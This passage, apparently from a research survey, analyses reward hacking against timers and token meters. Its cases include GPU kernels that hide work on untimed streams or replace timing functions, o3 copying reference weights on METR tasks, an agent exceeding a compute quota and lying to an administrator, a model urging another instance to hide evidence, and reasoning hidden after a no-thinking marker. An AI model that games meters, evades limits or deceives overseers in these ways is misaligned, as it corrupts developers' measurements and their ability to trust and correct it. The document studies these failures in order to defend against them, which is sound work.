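A common reward is the reference program's running time divided by the replacement's. In *Kevin*, for example, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) gave each correct program this ratio plus 0.3 points, and gave incorrect programs nothing. If the reference takes 10 milliseconds, a replacement measured at 5 milliseconds has a ratio of 2, one measured at 1 millisecond has a ratio of 10, and one measured at 0.01 milliseconds has a ratio of 1,000. Under a charge of one point per millisecond, the model could save at most 10 points compared with the reference.

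The speedup ratio is T/t, where T is the reference time and t is the measured time, so a small cut in t raises the ratio by about T/t² per millisecond. Each time t halves, the same small cut raises the ratio four times as much.

In Harford's model of polluting firms, tampering is limited because hiding more pollution eventually costs a firm more than it saves. That limit disappears when the reward is the ratio of reference time to measured time, because each additional unit of time hidden raises the reward by more than the one before. If the agent can bring the reading close enough to zero, the reward outweighs any fixed disincentive to tampering. Real readings can't reach zero because starting a program on a GPU takes some time, but the minimum can be thousands of times below the reference.

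When the reward is the reference's running time divided by the program's, a program can also raise its reward by slowing the reference. If it changes a setting so that the reference takes 100 milliseconds instead of 10, its reward rises tenfold although it runs no faster. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes a harness that guards against this by restoring the required settings before it times the reference.

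### Work that the timer missed

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, trained a model with this ratio on KernelBench, a public set of 250 GPU programming tasks. A GPU takes work from queues called streams and can process several at once. KernelBench's timer placed one mark in the main stream before the program ran and another after it, and measured the time between them. Some generated programs put work in additional streams they created. The GPU reached the second mark as soon as the main stream was clear, while the other streams were still busy. The harness waited for all the work to finish, but only after it had placed the second mark.

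In the first training set-up, 82 of the 250 programs (32.8 percent) used this loophole, and the apparent overall speedup was 18-fold. If that figure is a mean, a minority of false readings could easily have produced it. For example, if the other 168 programs averaged a 3-fold speedup, the 82 would have needed to average about 49-fold.

Li and colleagues found that instructions in the prompt were not enough, so they changed the timer to wait for every stream to finish before recording the end time. On the same tasks, their final programs had a mean speedup of 3.12 and a median of 1.42, and 226 of the 250 beat the reference by more than 1 percent. The drop in speedup from 18 to 3.12 isn't due to the timer alone, because they also closed other loopholes and changed how they processed rewards.

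Some programs shrank the task, for example by reducing the number of items to process at once. Others stored each output under the memory address of its input and returned it when a new input occupied the same address. The stored answer was wrong for the new input, but in a few cases it fell within the margin of error the check allowed. GitHub users found another exploit, in which the program returned a placeholder and did the calculation only when the harness compared the outputs, after the timer had stopped.

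A very large measured speedup can still be legitimate. One reference program multiplied a diagonal matrix by another matrix in full, including all the zeros off the diagonal. The trained model's version skipped those zeros and ran 64 times faster.

### Rejected submissions at NVIDIA

In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) at the chip maker NVIDIA counted exploits in a much larger set of programs. They had AI agents speed up code for 235 tasks drawn from current AI models. They did not train the agents, but passed the valid programs from each round to the agents in the next. Their checks rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5 percent.

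| What the program did | Submissions | Response | Real running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated with less precise numbers, then converted the result back | 259 | Worse output | Falls |
| Replaced the functions that report elapsed time | 134 | Tampering | Need not change |
| Put work on streams that the timer did not cover | 100 | Displacement | Need not change |
| Stored the output and replayed it in the timed runs | 67 | Tampering with the meter's input | Falls only in the test |

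The remaining 29 were rarer types, such as moving work to background threads.

The largest group of programs ran faster by using less precise arithmetic, not by exploiting the timer. Even a perfect timer would record a short time for them, and they would be just as useful for getting under a time limit. Only a stricter check of the outputs catches them. Lin and colleagues allow lower precision where the result stays within tight tolerances, and in those cases the saving is real.

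Replayed outputs are harder to classify. The timer correctly measured runs that did almost no work, but those runs did not represent how the program would behave on new inputs. Avida's organisms similarly lowered their readings by not copying themselves during the test.

The count leaves out exploits that the checks missed, and it may include some legitimate programs, because one of the checks was another language model's judgement of the code.

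### How training reinforces a false reading

Training can produce such exploits without any plan to deceive. Li and colleagues list the use of several streams among the legitimate techniques in their model's programs, because streams let a GPU run independent operations at the same time. A model could therefore add a stream for a good reason and get a false reading by accident. Lin and colleagues describe a program that recorded a sequence of GPU operations to replay it quickly. Through a mistake that a human programmer could also make, the program did not pass the recording's stream to its main calculation. The calculation therefore ran once during the recording, filled in the correct output, and was missing from every timed replay.

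A reward's effect depends on how training compares attempts. Li and colleagues, like Lamb and colleagues, compared each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same task. They then divided the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary. A program that scores below the average gets a negative result, and training makes the model less likely to generate it.

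Suppose a model writes eight correct programs for a task whose reference program takes 10 milliseconds. Seven have true speedups of 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.5. The eighth happens to put its work on an untimed stream, so it appears to be 50 times faster than the reference. The table shows the adjusted rewards under five rules.

| Reward | Program with the false reading | Fastest honest program |
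|---|---|---|
| Ratio, with no maximum | 2.65 | −0.35 |
| Ratio, with a maximum of 3 | 2.44 | 0.29 |
| Fixed charge per millisecond | 1.97 | 0.53 |
| Pass if faster than the reference | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Pass if at least twice as fast | 2.65 | −0.38 |

In a group of eight, no program's adjusted reward can exceed 2.65, so an apparent speedup of 5,000 would earn hardly more than one of 50. The unlimited ratio is harmful because it raises the group's average above the reward of every honest program. Training then makes even the fastest honest program less likely, although it is a real improvement on the reference.

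Without the division by the standard deviation, a larger false reading earns more. *Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares each program with the average of the others. With this method alone, the false reading in the example would earn about 49 points. *Dr. Kernel* also limits the measured speedup to 3, partly to keep rare timing errors from earning huge rewards, and with that limit the false reading would earn about 2 points.

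In CUDA-L1, a falsely high speed score can also affect the model through its prompts. Each prompt contains two earlier programs with their scores and an instruction to explain why one is faster. High-scoring programs are more likely to be selected, so a program with a falsely high score is likely to appear as an example to learn from.

Other exploits look more like the work of a model that has identified the test. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) describes a task in which GPT-5.5 had to write a program that replaces negative numbers with zero. The test inputs were all positive, so the correct output was identical to the input. GPT-5.5's program returned the input unchanged if it had the exact dimensions used in the test, and did the real computation otherwise. The shortcut scored a 374-fold speedup, the highest in the benchmark, but failed when the researchers supplied negative numbers.

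*KernelBench-Verified* describes skipping the calculation for inputs of a particular size as deliberate. The claim is persuasive because, although programmers often write special code for particular sizes, an input's size is no reason to skip the calculation.

### Whether a pass-or-fail limit would reinforce exploits less

A pass-or-fail time limit gives the same reward to every correct program that finishes in time, however low its measured time. No experiment seems to have compared how often models exploit the timer when trained under such a limit and when trained under a ratio. The comparison therefore rests on reasoning, and the example suggests that the result depends on how many programs pass the limit without exploiting the timer.

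If the limit is the reference's own time, four honest programs pass along with the one that has the false reading, and all five receive 0.77. Training still reinforces the exploit, but no more than it reinforces each honest program. If the limit is half the reference's time, only the program with the false reading passes, and training reinforces it as strongly as it does under the unlimited ratio. A limit that honest programs can't meet therefore has no advantage over no limit, which fits the argument that caps are most dangerous when they are tight.

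Baronio and colleagues found that their early, smaller models often copied the reference implementation instead of writing GPU code. They explain that when a model can't produce a correct program, exploits are likely to be the only attempts that earn any reward, so training reinforces them disproportionately. They switched to a more capable model, which was more likely to succeed without exploits, though it still found some.

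A reward that doesn't include speed can also reinforce exploits. Liu and colleagues examined AutoTriton, a model whose developers rewarded only correctness and required each program to contain code in Triton, a GPU language. About 10 percent of its programs on KernelBench's simplest tasks were exploits, including some that defined the required code but never ran it. These exploits evaded a rule about how to write the program rather than a timer, so they are only indirect evidence about time limits.

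Evidence from models already in use is also indirect. Shetty and Jain (2025) tested frontier models on GSO, a benchmark that asks them to speed up existing software and scores the result against a demanding threshold. On average, 30 percent of a model's solutions were exploits, and 18 percent of attempts were exploits that passed the correctness tests. For OpenAI's o3, which has also interfered with timers, the share of attempts that were passing exploits was as high as 30 percent. A threshold doesn't stop models from trying exploits, but these models learned this behavior in earlier training, which may have used other rewards.

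A limit also gives no reward for improving a program once it passes. Several projects have chosen a middle course between setting a limit and rewarding the speedup itself. In *CUDA Agent*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a reward of −1 for an incorrect program, 1 for a correct one, 2 for one more than 5 percent faster than the standard version, and 3 for one that also beats an automatically optimized version by that margin. They report that these stepped rewards worked significantly better than rewarding the speedup itself. They chose them because raw speedups are prone to outliers and favour easy tasks, and they relied on other measures to stop exploits.

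*AMDKernelVault* (2026) gives 1.4 points for a correct program and up to 1.5 more for speed, reaching the maximum at a speedup of 4. A program with CUDA-L1's median speedup of 1.42 would earn about 1.5 points, and GPT-5.5's false speedup of 374 would earn 2.9, about twice as much. If the reward were proportional to speedup, the false result would earn 263 times as much.

Capping the reward limits what a program can gain from a false speed reading, but other shortcuts can still earn reward. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, limited the reward to between 0 and 1 and gave about half the maximum to a correct program that only matched the standard optimized version. They still found six kinds of exploit, all of which avoided writing a real GPU program, for example by calling the existing operation and adding zeros to its result. Such a program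 can earn a good part of the reward without a false reading.

### Hardened timers

Developers have mostly responded by protecting the meter. Li and colleagues make the timer wait for every stream, reject placeholder outputs, and have another model inspect any program whose reward jumps, using a database of known exploits. They also repeat the measurement on a second GPU when a speedup exceeds 3x or is more than twice the previous record. The repeat catches random errors, but a program that hides work from the timer will get the same false reading on both GPUs.

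Lin and colleagues detect replaced timing functions by checking whether the functions are still at the same place in memory after a program has run. They count background threads, copy the inputs to new addresses before each run so that a program can't use an old address to find a stored answer, and repeat the correctness test on random inputs. They also prohibit additional streams. This penalizes legitimate programs that would benefit from running operations in parallel, though Lin and colleagues think few of the heavy calculations in language models would benefit.

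More random inputs don't catch an exploit if they all share the property it depends on. Li and colleagues test each program on 1,000 inputs because they found the usual five insufficient. But if the input generator produces only positive numbers, GPT-5.5's shortcut still passes all 1,000 tests.

Some developers also forbid exploits in the prompt. The agents in *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) sometimes reported speedups of more than 1,000-fold by returning stored outputs, so the project added explicit rules to every agent's initial prompt. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* also uses such instructions, but for enforcement it relies on automatic checks that disqualify any program whose code alters the timing functions, the reference or the evaluation.

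Exploits still get past these defences. In tests by Lin and colleagues, some agents disguised machine code as ordinary text inside their programs, so reviewers reading the source could not see what it did. *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, by Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, describes live programming competitions with public evaluation code, where the automatic verifier passed exploits that manipulated the timer or produced physically impossible scores. Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to the group's benchmark, warns that new exploits appear after each fix and are often harder to detect, and recommends that people inspect any program with a high score.

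A timer is easier to protect when it runs separately from the code it measures. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) puts the generated program into a complete AI system and uses a separate process to time the system's response. Work on a hidden stream either delays the response, and is timed, or finishes too late and corrupts the answer. Stored outputs soon cause errors because later calculations depend on them thousands of times. This resembles the repair that finally worked in Avida, which measured the behaviour that gave an organism its advantage. However, timing a complete system may be too slow for training, which requires timing a very large number of programs.

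Physics provides a further check. Lin and colleagues calculate the shortest time in which the hardware could do each task and score a program by

1 / (1 + (t − m) / (b − m)),

where t is the reading, m is the calculated minimum and b is the time of an already optimized program. If m is 50 and b is 100, a reading of 100 scores 0.5 and a reading of 50 scores 1. The score stays below 1 only while the reading is above the minimum, since a false reading of 10 would score 5. Lin and colleagues therefore treat any reading below the minimum as a reason to investigate. They don't treat it as proof of an exploit, because the calculation considers the size of the inputs and not their values, so a program that takes advantage of repeated values could honestly beat it.

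This check catches only impossible readings. If the minimum possible runtime is 50 and a legitimate program takes 90, an exploit that produces a false reading of 60 still passes. During training, the check would also make exploits with believable readings more common, because only those would still be rewarded.

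## OpenAI's o3 on METR's timed tasks

Most of the false readings in GPU code came from models in training, or from agents that built on programs from earlier rounds. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, found similar behaviour in a model that received no reward for its scores. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (Von Arx, Chan and Barnes, June 2025) describes how an early version of OpenAI's o3 behaved on two sets of tasks, RE-Bench and HCAST. *Reward hacking* means raising the score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. RE-Bench consists of AI research engineering problems, some of which are scored partly or wholly on running time. HCAST is broader and consists mostly of software tasks.

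| Tasks | Runs with reward hacking | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Optimize LLM Foundry | 21 of 21 | 100% |
| Optimize a Kernel | 6 of 24 | 25% |
| Other RE-Bench tasks | 12 of 83 | 14% |
| All of RE-Bench | 39 of 128 | 30% |
| HCAST | not given here | 0.7% |

Both named tasks reward a shorter running time, and together they account for 27 of the 39 cases. The kernel task's 6 of 24 is compatible with a true rate from about 10 to 47 percent. OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card*, an earlier document, reports 5 of the 24 and counts only successful tampering with the scoring function. It also puts reward hacking at roughly 1 percent of all attempts, although on one task it happened every time.

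These counts don't establish that timing a task leads a model to cheat, because RE-Bench also let o3 read the scoring code. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) offers a partial check. Across the 13 models tested on its multi-step tasks, exploits were most common when the task was to speed up a program. But o3's exploit rate was 14.5 percent on those tasks and 13.2 percent on searching server logs, which has no speed score. With ten instances of each kind of task and six steps in each instance, that gap amounts to less than one exploit. Access to the scorer mattered more. When Thaman moved the grading files out of reach, checked each step and randomized intermediate outputs, the exploit rate across all models fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, and they completed almost as many tasks as before.

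### A false timer and a copied answer

In Optimize a Kernel, the agent has to make a GPU operation run faster. In some runs, o3 tampered with the meter by replacing the calls to the timing functions so that they would record a minimal running time.

Optimize LLM Foundry went wrong in a different way. The agent has to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model while still producing almost the same model. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, published a participant's replication of the task, including the instructions. The score is the logarithm of the script's running time in seconds, and lower is better. It counts only if the new model's weights differ from those of a reference model by less than 5.3 in total.

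A script can meet both conditions by copying the reference model instead of training one. The copy is identical to the reference, so it passes the check by a wider margin than most legitimate speedups would. The timing is also accurate, since the script finishes in a few seconds. But the script would be useless on other data because it no longer trains anything.

Of the five responses, copying counts as a worse output that the checker can't recognize. Like the low-precision GPU programs, it would work just as well against a time limit. The 21 runs out of 21 are the most striking number in METR's results, but they are therefore weak evidence that penalties are more exposed than caps. The altered timing functions in the kernel task bear on that question much more directly.

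The form of the score affects how much a shortcut is rewarded. Suppose the original script takes 300 seconds, an honest improvement takes 150 and a copying script takes 5. On the logarithmic score, the honest improvement gains 0.69 and the copying script gains 4.09, about six times as much. A flat charge per second would reward copying about twice as much as the honest improvement, and a pass-or-fail limit of 200 seconds would reward both equally. The logarithmic score grows without bound as the measured time approaches zero, as does the speedup ratio used to train GPU code generators, but the logarithm grows more slowly.

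### What an evaluation adds to a training result

The scores in METR's tests did not change the model, so they can't have reinforced a false reading that o3 first produced by accident, as training on a timer might. o3 probably brought a tendency to exploit scoring from its earlier training and also worked out from the instructions and the scoring code that an exploit would score well.

METR also asked o3 whether one such plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" 10 times out of 10. This makes it hard to argue that o3 had misunderstood what people wanted. The answers don't prove that it knowingly went against the user in each run, because a model can answer a direct question correctly without having considered it while working. But they do distinguish this case from the AI Scientist's edited time limit, where it was unclear whether anything had identified the limit as a rule.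 They also fit other evidence that a trained model's goals can follow a meter's reading instead of what the meter was meant to measure.

Some fragments of o3's reasoning in the replication are more direct. In one, the model wrote that "real training is unnecessary for scoring", and in another it looked for the reference weights to copy. The fragments come from a few partial traces because OpenAI hides most of o3's reasoning.

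It is less clear where the tendency comes from. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of published models, each with one model from before reinforcement learning on reasoning problems and one from after. The test settings included a data-entry job in which an article to be summarized was missing, and a model could pass the automatic check by inventing the summary. In all four pairs, the models exploited their instructions more often after the training, with relative increases of 32 to 170 percent. The average increase was 301 percent in coding settings and 43 percent elsewhere.

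Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues can't tell whether these models learned particular exploits in training or a general style of reasoning that leads to them. Some of the earlier models also had trouble getting far enough in the harder settings to cheat. None of the eight settings charges for time or computing. Still, the result gives an operator a reason to worry about more than the timer used in training, because a model that learned to exploit one score may try the same with a resource meter it didn't encounter in training.

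### Requests and threats

METR tried several prompts, with 20 runs for each. Asking o3 not to cheat changed little, and presenting the work as part of an effort to combat Alzheimer's disease made no significant difference either. Twenty runs are too few to detect a moderate effect. A fall in the true cheating rate from 80 to 60 percent, for example, could easily pass for chance. But they are enough to show that a request doesn't reliably stop the behaviour.

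The replication that BlueDot published repeated Optimize LLM Foundry using a public version of the task and used GPT-5 to judge each run. Under the original instructions, o3 cheated in all 10 runs. Adding a sentence that said o3 could not just copy the reference model and had to train its own did not help. Neither did rewriting the instructions in full to list copying among the forbidden actions, or wording them as a casual request from a colleague.

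o3 did cheat less when the participant added a short sentence saying that any attempt at cheating would lead to disqualification. It cheated in 3 of 10 runs and tried plausible ways of speeding up the training in the other seven. If the sentence had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3 times in 1,000. However, the participant tried several prompts and so had several chances to find one that seemed to work.

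The participant guesses that the threat changed which rules the model expected someone to enforce. In some traces, o3 had referred to a scoreboard and an automatic grader. If so, the threat worked like the threat of inspection in the pollution models, and it would stop working on a model that had learned that no one checks. The experiment covered only copied answers, so it is unknown whether the same threat would protect a timer.

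Later models respond to requests unevenly. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents data-prediction tasks with planted shortcuts that raise the public score but fail on new data. A rule against relying on these shortcuts reduced reward hacking only from 60.2 to 54.0 percent of runs on average. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the reduction, falling from 62.2 to 37.8 percent, while DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated more often with the rule than without it. Most agents showed in their transcripts that they had recognized the shortcut. Asking the agents to judge whether each experiment was valid as they logged it made no difference.

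Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had more success with prompts that forbade the exact exploit they were measuring. Such prompts brought the exploit rate close to zero in a setting where the model could reach a sales quota by recording an invalid sale, but helped much less in coding tasks with one incorrect test. They point out that an operator would rarely know every exploit in advance. An instruction not to touch the timer is easy to add, but it is a weak defence when the model can write to the timer.

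### Hard limits on the same models

METR's o3 results include no condition with a hard time limit, so they can't show whether o3 would have interfered with a time limit less often than with a speed score. A fair comparison would give the same model two versions of the same kernel task, one scored by running time and one that passes any correct program that finishes within a fixed limit. Both versions would need to give the model the same access to the timer, and the limit would have to be achievable by an honest program.

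A test by Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, does involve a cap. OpenAI describes it in the system card for o3 and the smaller o4-mini. An agent had an urgent training job to run, but its quota of 100 compute credits was too small. Its instructions prohibited changing the quota. The agent raised a subagent's quota from 100 to 500 credits and delegated the job to it. When a system administrator later asked about the unusual allocation, the agent falsely claimed to have stayed within the original limit.

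This is a clearer case of getting round a cap than the AI Scientist's, because an explicit instruction protected the limit. It also has the high shadow price and the access to the setting that the argument against caps requires. But Apollo gave the agent a goal and strongly nudged it to pursue it, and the quota made honest success impossible. OpenAI presents the case as an example and doesn't report how often the behavior occurred. The example also doesn't include a version that charges per credit instead of setting a quota.

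Thaman provides weaker evidence about tight limits but covers more models. Harder versions of the benchmark's tasks had tighter time and memory budgets, along with more data, more misleading files and stricter checks. The exploit rate for o3 rose from 11.8 percent on the standard tasks to 19.6 percent on the harder ones. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from zero to 1.8 percent, too small a change to be significant by itself, but no model's rate fell. Two models, o1 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, tried to change the constraints themselves, especially on the harder tasks. One would expect this if a binding limit becomes an obstacle, but the budgets changed along with everything else that made the tasks harder.

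A limit can also lead an agent to fake its work, even if the agent doesn't tamper with the limit. Every run in Thaman's benchmark had a 15-minute timeout. In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking script and saw that it required a trained model but never loaded it. The agent then submitted an empty file with invented performance figures, which it justified in its reasoning by citing time constraints. It is uncertain whether the timeout caused this, since a model's stated reason may not be its actual one.

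### Late clocks and time horizons

METR notes that human test-takers did something similar when they occasionally failed to start the clock on time. Someone with eight hours for a task who starts the clock half an hour after beginning work can work for eight and a half hours while the clock shows eight. This is tampering with a metered cap to gain half an hour of slack, unless the person forgot to start the clock, in which case the reading is still false but they weren't seeking slack.

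METR also put a price on time in some of these tests. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) explain in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that people who attempted HCAST tasks earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. Because of the speed bonus, even someone who finished well within a time limit could gain if the clock started late. METR recorded the test-takers' screens and audio to prevent cheating, which gave it a second record of their working time, independent of the clock.

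METR uses the human times to measure AI models. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes in 50% of attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The length of an HCAST task is the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it. If one of three such people records half their true time, the task appears about a fifth shorter than it is, and a model that completes it gets too little credit.

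Cheating by the models has a much larger effect. METR scored o3's successful reward hacks as failures, which gave a time horizon of about an hour and a half. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the estimate depended mostly on how it scored cheating. Counting cheating attempts as failures gave 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5 to 40. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, because METR then had no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

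GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating among the public models that METR had evaluated with the same agent program. METR counts a run as cheating when the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. In one of METR's examples, a submission exposed a hidden set of tests. In the other, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. These examples show that the wider tendency to cheat has outlasted o3, but neither involves a timer, so they don't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol would also alter a timing function.

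A simple trend across models is hard to draw. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) cites METR's count of reward hacking by GPT-5, 18 of 789 runs (2.3 percent) on RE-Bench and HCAST combined. This isn't directly comparable with o3's 30 percent on RE-Bench, because HCAST produced far fewer cases for o3 and the combined rate depends on how many runs came from each set. Detection is also imperfect. According to *EvilGenie*, METR found that a judge model missed about one in six cases of reward hacking.

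METR is somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for people to detect it. It would be more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to evade the monitoring. OpenAI had already told METR of incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another instance to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. A confidentiality agreement required OpenAI to approve the post in which METR published these findings, but METR states that the review did not change its conclusions.

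## Reasoning models charged for tokens

METR timed the code that models wrote, but developers can also charge a model for the text it writes while working out an answer. A *reasoning model* begins with a thinking phase, where it tries approaches, checks them and backtracks, and then writes a shorter solution for the user. The thinking phase can run to more than ten thousand tokens, and each token takes computation, so developers want the model to think less on easy questions.

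Some developers reward the model for skipping the thinking phase, which requires metering only part of the output. Others charge the model for every token.

### A bonus for skipping the thinking phase

*Learning When to Think* (Tu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoThink, a training method of the first kind. Its models write a marker token at the end of the thinking phase. If an answer opens with that marker, the thinking phase is empty and the training program classifies the answer as non-thinking. A correct answer earns 2 points without thinking and 1 with it, while a wrong answer loses 1 point without thinking and earns 0 with it.

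The program checks only the marker's position, so a model can write the marker first and then do its usual reasoning in the space meant for the solution. This is displacement, as with GenProg's sleeping programs. If the model answers correctly with probability p either way, it averages p points when it reasons openly and 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, when it reasons after the marker. Hidden reasoning therefore scores higher whenever p is above one half, and at 90 percent accuracy it averages 1.7 points instead of 0.9.

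In *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking*, Gan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found this behaviour when they tested AutoThink's models on AIME24, the 2024 questions from a difficult American mathematics competition. After the first of AutoThink's three training stages, "non-thinking" answers averaged 10,845 tokens and "thinking" answers 11,976. In one example, the model opened with the marker, wrote "Wait" and "Alternatively" as it reconsidered its work, and wrote the marker again when it had finished reasoning.

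The basic rewards do not fully explain this. The first-stage model answers only 27 percent of AIME24 questions correctly, and at that accuracy hidden reasoning would lose 0.19 points on average while open reasoning would earn 0.27. The model may have learned the habit on easier training questions. An adjustment to the first-stage rewards may also have contributed. Tu and colleagues reduced the rewards for whichever kind of answer made up more than half of a batch, because otherwise the model soon went back to thinking about every question. If three-quarters of the answers have a thinking phase, a correct thinking answer earns 0.5 points instead of 1, and a wrong one loses 0.5. Hidden reasoning then earns more than open reasoning at any accuracy above 25 percent. Like the adjusted prices in the budget experiments, these rewards depend on a measurement, in this case the share of answers classed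 as thinking, and a 10,000-token answer counts as non-thinking if it opens with the marker.

Tu and colleagues acknowledge under their limitations that the model may reason after the marker. This displaced reasoning offset only part of AutoThink's reduction in computing. They report that the smaller of their two main models went from 10,633 tokens per answer to 5,108 by the end of the third stage, while its accuracy rose from 48.6 to 51.7 percent.

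### Hidden reasoning without a bonus

Hidden reasoning can arise without the bonus. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen3, a model that can work with or without a thinking phase, using prompts that contained an empty, already closed thinking phase. The reward depended only on the final answer. As the largest model's accuracy rose from 17 to 43 percent, its answers grew from about 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and its use of words such as "wait" rose from 1.3 to 13 per answer.

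Zhu and colleagues also tested whether this was the same reasoning the model normally does in its thinking phase. They identified a small component of the model's internal activity that distinguishes its two modes, and replaced that component in the trained model with its value from the original. This removed 75 percent of the accuracy gain. When they instead exaggerated the changes made by training, the model began writing the end-of-thinking marker near the end of its answers, although it had never opened a thinking phase.

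Closing the thinking phase works like capping that part of the output at zero tokens. Longer reasoning gives more correct answers, so the cap has a high shadow price, and training moved the reasoning to the part with no limit. When a meter covers only part of the output, a cap therefore displaces reasoning just as a price does.

Results from *AdaptThink* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a method similar to AutoThink but with a much smaller bonus, support the same conclusion. Zhang, Lin and colleagues gave 1 point for a correct answer and 0.05 more for opening with the marker. During training, they made half of the answers open with it, since the original model almost never did so. They also released versions with smaller bonuses, which Gan and colleagues tested on five sets of questions. Non-thinking answers averaged 3,246 tokens with no bonus, 4,103 with a bonus of 0.02 and 2,281 with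 the full 0.05. If the bonus were the main cause of hidden reasoning, the version without one should have had the shortest non-thinking answers. The comparison is rough, because each version skipped the thinking phase on different questions.

A bonus still matters when the model can choose. With equal rewards, a model that needs to reason loses no reward by doing so in the thinking phase. The bonus rewards writing the marker first, and when the model does that, the meter reading is wrong as well.

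### A separate limit for each question

Gan and colleagues kept AutoThink's rewards but added a token limit for non-thinking answers. During training, the model answers each question several times, and some attempts usually include a thinking phase. The training program measures the solutions that follow the thinking phase in those attempts and sets the limit for that question at twice their mean length. They reasoned that a solution written after thinking contains little further reasoning, so a genuine non-thinking answer should be about as long. If no attempt at a question has a thinking phase, the limit is 1,000 tokens.

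| Answer | AutoThink's basic reward | Reward with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking, correct | 1 | 1 |
| Thinking, wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Non-thinking, correct, within the limit | 2 | 2 |
| Non-thinking, wrong, within the limit | −1 | −1 |
| Non-thinking, correct, over the limit | 2 | −2 |
| Non-thinking, wrong, over the limit | −1 | −2 |

In one of Gan and colleagues' examples, the original model used 1,342 tokens thinking about a continued fraction problem and 479 writing the solution. If all its attempts had been like this one, the limit would have been 958 tokens. An answer that opened with the marker and then contained all 1,821 tokens would lose 2 points even if correct, which is a worse score than a short wrong answer would get. Their trained model solved the problem in 579 tokens without a thinking phase.

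To test the limit's effect, they repeated the training without it. They counted a non-thinking answer as reward hacking if it contained words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" or "Double-Check". Without the limit, the rate was 3.9 percent after 100 training steps, 17.9 percent after 300 and 94.2 percent after 500. With it, the rates at the same steps were 0, 7.2 and 5.1 percent. Since the rewards were otherwise the same, this is strong evidence that training without the limit reinforced the hidden reasoning and that the limit prevented this.

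The final model's rate was below 10 percent on every set of questions, which may be close to the ordinary rate for such words. In a similar check on different questions, Zhang and colleagues found them in 9.5 percent of solutions that the original small model wrote after a full thinking phase. A word search would also miss reasoning that doesn't use those words, so the lengths in the next table are better evidence. The table's figures all come from tests that Gan and colleagues ran on models trained from the same small original model.

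| Training | Non-thinking answers on AIME24 (tokens) | Thinking answers on AIME24 (tokens) | All answers, five sets (tokens) | Correct, five sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 16,865 | 12,736 | 37.0% |
| AutoThink, first stage | 10,845 | 11,976 | 8,140 | 34.5% |
| AutoThink, second stage | 7,870 | 12,777 | 8,770 | 40.3% |
| AutoThink, third stage | 4,537 | 10,655 | 6,352 | 40.0% |
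| AdaptThink, bonus of 0.05 | 4,076 | 11,137 | 5,104 | 36.1% |
| AutoThink's rewards with a limit per question | 995 | 8,633 | 5,893 | 41.0% |

The per-question limit gave the shortest non-thinking answers and the highest accuracy, and total token use fell by 54 percent. For two other original models, Gan and colleagues report savings of about 41 and 51 percent, with slightly better accuracy than before. AdaptThink saved more tokens than their method, but its non-thinking answers contained more hidden reasoning. An operator who cares only about the bill might prefer AdaptThink, though its accuracy was about five percentage points lower.

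Skipping the thinking phase also explains little of the saving. With the per-question limit, the model still began 98 percent of its AIME24 answers with a thinking phase, but the phase was much shorter, even though training did not directly reward shorter thinking. It may have shortened because training cut off every answer at about 16,000 tokens, and an answer cut off before reaching a result earned nothing. Zhang and colleagues saw answers shorten for that reason in a run that never rewarded skipping. But the cut-off can't be the whole explanation, because when Gan and colleagues removed the per-question limit, token use on AIME24 did not keep falling.

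### Why one limit for all questions does less

Gan and colleagues say that AdaptThink already limited the length of non-thinking answers, but used the same limit for every question, and that this explains why it prevented less hidden reasoning. Suppose an honest solution takes 50 tokens for an arithmetic problem and 900 for a competition problem, while hidden reasoning about the arithmetic problem takes 400. A uniform limit of 300 tokens rules out the hidden reasoning, but also the honest solution to the competition problem. A uniform limit of 1,800 allows both. Separate limits of 100 tokens for the arithmetic problem and 1,800 for the competition problem allow both honest solutions and rule out the hidden reasoning about the arithmetic.

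The argument is sound, but AdaptThink is uncertain evidence for it. Zhang and colleagues present their method as a bonus conditional on accuracy. When they checked, they found thinking words in 7.9 percent of the smaller model's non-thinking answers, slightly below the original model's rate when it skipped thinking. For the larger model, the rate rose from 0.9 to 4.2 percent. They suggest giving no reward to answers that contain hidden reasoning if the goal is to eliminate it.

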